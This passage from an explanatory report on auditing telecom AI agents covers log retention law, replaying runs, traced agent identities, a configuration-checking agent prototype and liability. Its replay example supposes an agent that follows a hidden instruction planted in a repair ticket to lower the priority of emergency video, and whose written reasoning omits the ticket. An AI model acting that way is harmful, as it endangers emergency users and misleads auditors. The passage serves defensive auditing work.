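**Privacy law** limits what an operator can keep, because traces may contain customers' repair tickets, their phones' locations and engineers' names. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, allows a company to keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and telecom privacy rules further restrict the use of traffic and location data. For high-risk AI systems, the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which datenschutz-notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* describes as a "legal baseline"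 for retention schedules. But under the Act, other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different period, so the operator can't treat the minimum as permission to store every ticket.

Leaving personal data out of the short record is safest. The record can refer to a ticket by number and to an engineer by a code, with the names kept in a separate system that few people can open. The operator should also log who reads the audit records, because those records show where the network is weak.

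### Explanations and replays

Unlike a log, which records what happened, an explanation is a claim about why it happened. Language models can produce fluent explanations on request, and many also write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers have repeatedly found that this written reasoning can omit information that changed the model's answer. An auditor should keep it as a source of leads but check it against the recorded inputs.

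Suppose the load agent lowers the priority of emergency video and writes that it did so because the cell was congested. The cell was congested, but a repair ticket in the agent's input also contained a hidden instruction to lower the priority, and the written reasoning doesn't mention the ticket.

An auditor can test the explanation by replaying the run. The auditor loads the same model version, instructions and memory, supplies the same inputs, and uses the recorded tool outputs instead of calling the tools, so no command reaches the network. The auditor then repeats the run without the suspicious sentence. If the agent lowers the priority in 90 of 100 replays with the sentence and in 2 of 100 without it, the sentence was very probably the cause.

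A single replay isn't enough, because it may give a different answer from the original. Many models choose their words partly at random. Even when engineers turn off this randomness, servers process requests in varying batches and may add numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the rounding. That small difference can change one word and, with it, the rest of the text.

Missing evidence is a bigger problem. The agent's memory may have changed since the incident, or the system may have saved a tool's answer without recording when the underlying measurement was taken. If the model is rented, the provider may also have replaced or withdrawn the version the agent used. The contract should guarantee access to old versions for as long as the operator keeps its traces. Without that access, the operator can test only the current model, which gives weak evidence of how the old one behaved.

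### The Telefónica-backed project

A TM Forum project sponsored by Telefónica, Orange, Vodafone and Telstra has tried to produce evidence of what agents did automatically. It combines identity, policy, observability (seeing what an agent does as it works) and evidence. Patricia Díez Muñoz, a security director at Telefónica, told TM Forum that operators must be able to verify who is acting, control what is allowed and "prove what actually happened".

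*Zero-Trust Agents for Autonomous Networks* (2026), by Solo.io, a software company that supplied much of the technology, describes a system for tracing what agents did. A registry lists the approved agents, and each one receives a verifiable identity. When an agent delegates work, the system records the link between the two agents. A gateway checks each call to another agent or tool. Monitoring software records the agents' decisions, tool calls and exchanges with the model, along with the results of the gateway's checks, and joins them into one trace. An auditor can then follow an action back through the chain of delegation to the rule that allowed it.

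The team showed three cases at a TM Forum event in Copenhagen in June 2026. In the first, the agents stayed within their limits, and the system captured a full trace. In the second, a non-malicious agent tried to reach data outside its area, and the gateway blocked and recorded the attempt. In the third, an attacker took over an agent, and the system detected the takeover, contained the agent and preserved the records.

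Solo.io says an operator with such controls could identify the responsible agent in minutes instead of weeks. This is plausible because the trace already connects the evidence, but Solo.io sells the software and gives no measured times or detection rates. Neither published account covers a site losing its network connection or an intruder editing the records, so an edge operator would have to add protection against both.

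The project also proposes three TM Forum documents on governing agents, their policies and their connections. They still have placeholder numbers such as "IG14xx-A", so an operator can't yet cite them in a contract.

### An agent that checks security settings

An auditor also needs to know whether the network's settings met the security rules at the time. *Agentic AI for 6G* (Chatzimiltis, Boloursaz Mashhadi and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that checks the configuration files of base station software against 3GPP and O-RAN specifications.

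The researchers divided about 1,000 pages of specifications into 6,400 short passages that software can search by meaning. One agent reads a configuration file, compares it with the relevant passages, lists violations and writes a corrected file. A second agent reviews the result and sends it back if it finds mistakes. In the most elaborate version, a third agent writes the search queries.

The team tested four configuration files, three times each, with three language models. The table shows the accuracy and average response time of each version.

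| Model | No search | Checking agent writes the queries | Separate agent writes the queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 58%, 31 s | 25%, 37 s | 75%, 54 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67%, 38 s | 17%, 47 s | 83%, 110 s |
| Mistral Large | 50%, 56 s | 33%, 98 s | 67%, 126 s |

Giving the checking agent access to the specifications made it less accurate unless another agent wrote the queries. The researchers suggest that poorly chosen passages distracted the models. The best result, 83%, was 10 correct runs out of 12. Even if the runs were independent, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 52% to 98%. The runs covered only four files, each tested three times, so they provide less information than 12 different files would. Newer models might do better, and a response time of one or two minutes is already acceptable for an audit.

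The agents sometimes found a real violation but cited the wrong specification. The paper's worked example contains a similar error. A file had turned off protection against tampering with users' data on the radio link. The checking agent correctly objected, but one of the passages it cited concerns control messages between pieces of network equipment. The reviewing agent was instructed to check every citation but reported no issues.

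A "compliant" result from this prototype also would not show that a site meets the specifications, because Chatzimiltis and colleagues instructed the agents to judge only what appears in the file. A missing protection therefore can't make a file fail. In the example, the checking agent called encryption between two parts of the base station mandatory, but listed its absence only as an "out-of-scope" recommendation.

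The checking agent therefore needs auditing too. An attacker who compromised it could make it report that a vulnerable site was compliant, suppress alerts or insert harmful changes. An attacker might also achieve this without breaking into the agent, by feeding it false specifications or security events. The researchers' wider design also adds successful corrections to the agent's knowledge base, so a mistake that passed review could become an example for later checks.

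Adding more agents doesn't solve the problem, because they would need checking too. The operator should first use ordinary code to check every rule that is simple enough. In the worked example, a short script could have detected that encryption was off, and would have given the same answer every time. The checking agent can handle rules that need interpretation, with read-only access. The access-control project by Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone similarly prevents the AI from implementing its own proposals. The operator can also mix in files with known faults and count how many the agent misses. A person outside the team that runs the agent should check a random sample of its results, including files it passed.

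### What Article 12 of the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation (European Commission, *Article 12*). Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the July 2026 amendments, shows no changes to Article 12.

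The Act lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For a high-risk network agent, it doesn't specify whether the log must contain the model version, the permission or the full input, and Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains, replays or explanations. Sharma claims that the Guard Rail Validation log meets the Act's record-keeping requirement. The log probably meets part of the requirement, but without the inputs or model version, an operator would struggle to identify some of the risks and changes named in Article 12.

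Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The provider's instructions must explain, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. Authorities can request the provider's logs if they give reasons. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so once the logs are deleted, an investigator could have a full description of an agent but no record of what it did. Operators should keep records of serious incidents for much longer than six months.

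An operator whose agents are not high-risk still needs similar records to investigate outages and report them under telecom law.

### Who is responsible for what

If the ambulance's video fails, four companies may each hold part of the evidence. The table shows a practical way to divide it among them, with the stadium operator as the site tenant.

| Company | Main responsibility | Evidence it should supply | What remains unsettled |
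|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Set the agent's task and limits, supervise it and report incidents | Action records and approvals | Which changes make it the agent's legal provider |
| Equipment vendor | Supply equipment and software that work as documented | Controller logs, versions and known faults | Who answers if equipment reports success but changes nothing |
| Model provider | Document the model and announce changes | Version history and access to old versions | How much it must tell a company with which it has no contract |
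| Site tenant | Control its own agents and access to the room | Its agents' requests, and door and visitor records | What it owes the operator beyond their contract |

Under the AI Act, a vendor that sells a high-risk agent under its own name is the provider, and the operator that uses it is the deployer. An operator that builds such an agent for itself is both. An operator also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk agent or changes an agent's purpose, as in the fire-control example. The original provider must then give the operator technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing.

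The European Commission's *Article 25* exempts an original provider from this duty if the provider clearly stated that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A vendor could put that statement in its standard terms, so an operator that plans a high-risk use should look for it before buying.

The Act requires written agreements with suppliers, but it exempts companies that publish tools under a free and open-source licence. This exemption does not cover suppliers of general-purpose models. An operator that uses an open-source MCP server may therefore have no supplier that is required to explain the server's faults.

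The written agreement works best when the companies deal with each other directly. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) points out that a company often reaches a model through a cloud service and has no contract with the model's provider. Agents also call outside services while they run. If the stadium agent looks up a weather forecast, the forecaster may not know that its service has become part of a high-risk system. Schnurr leaves open whether such services are exempt, since free access is not the same as an open-source licence.

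Neither model provider can test for conflicts between agents without knowing the other agent and the site. The operator is usually the only company that can do so, and NGMN already holds it accountable for whatever its agents initiate. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) analyzes the division of duties using principles including control and foreseeability. By that reasoning, the stadium should be responsible for who enters the equipment room, even though the AI Act may give it no role in relation to the operator's agent.

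The logging rules leave a similar gap, because each company has to keep only the logs it controls. The operator might hold the commands, the cloud provider the model's inputs and outputs, and the stadium the door records, and each might delete its logs at a different time. The operator's contracts should therefore give it a copy of the relevant logs as they are produced, set one retention period for all parties, and require each company to preserve its evidence as soon as another reports an incident.
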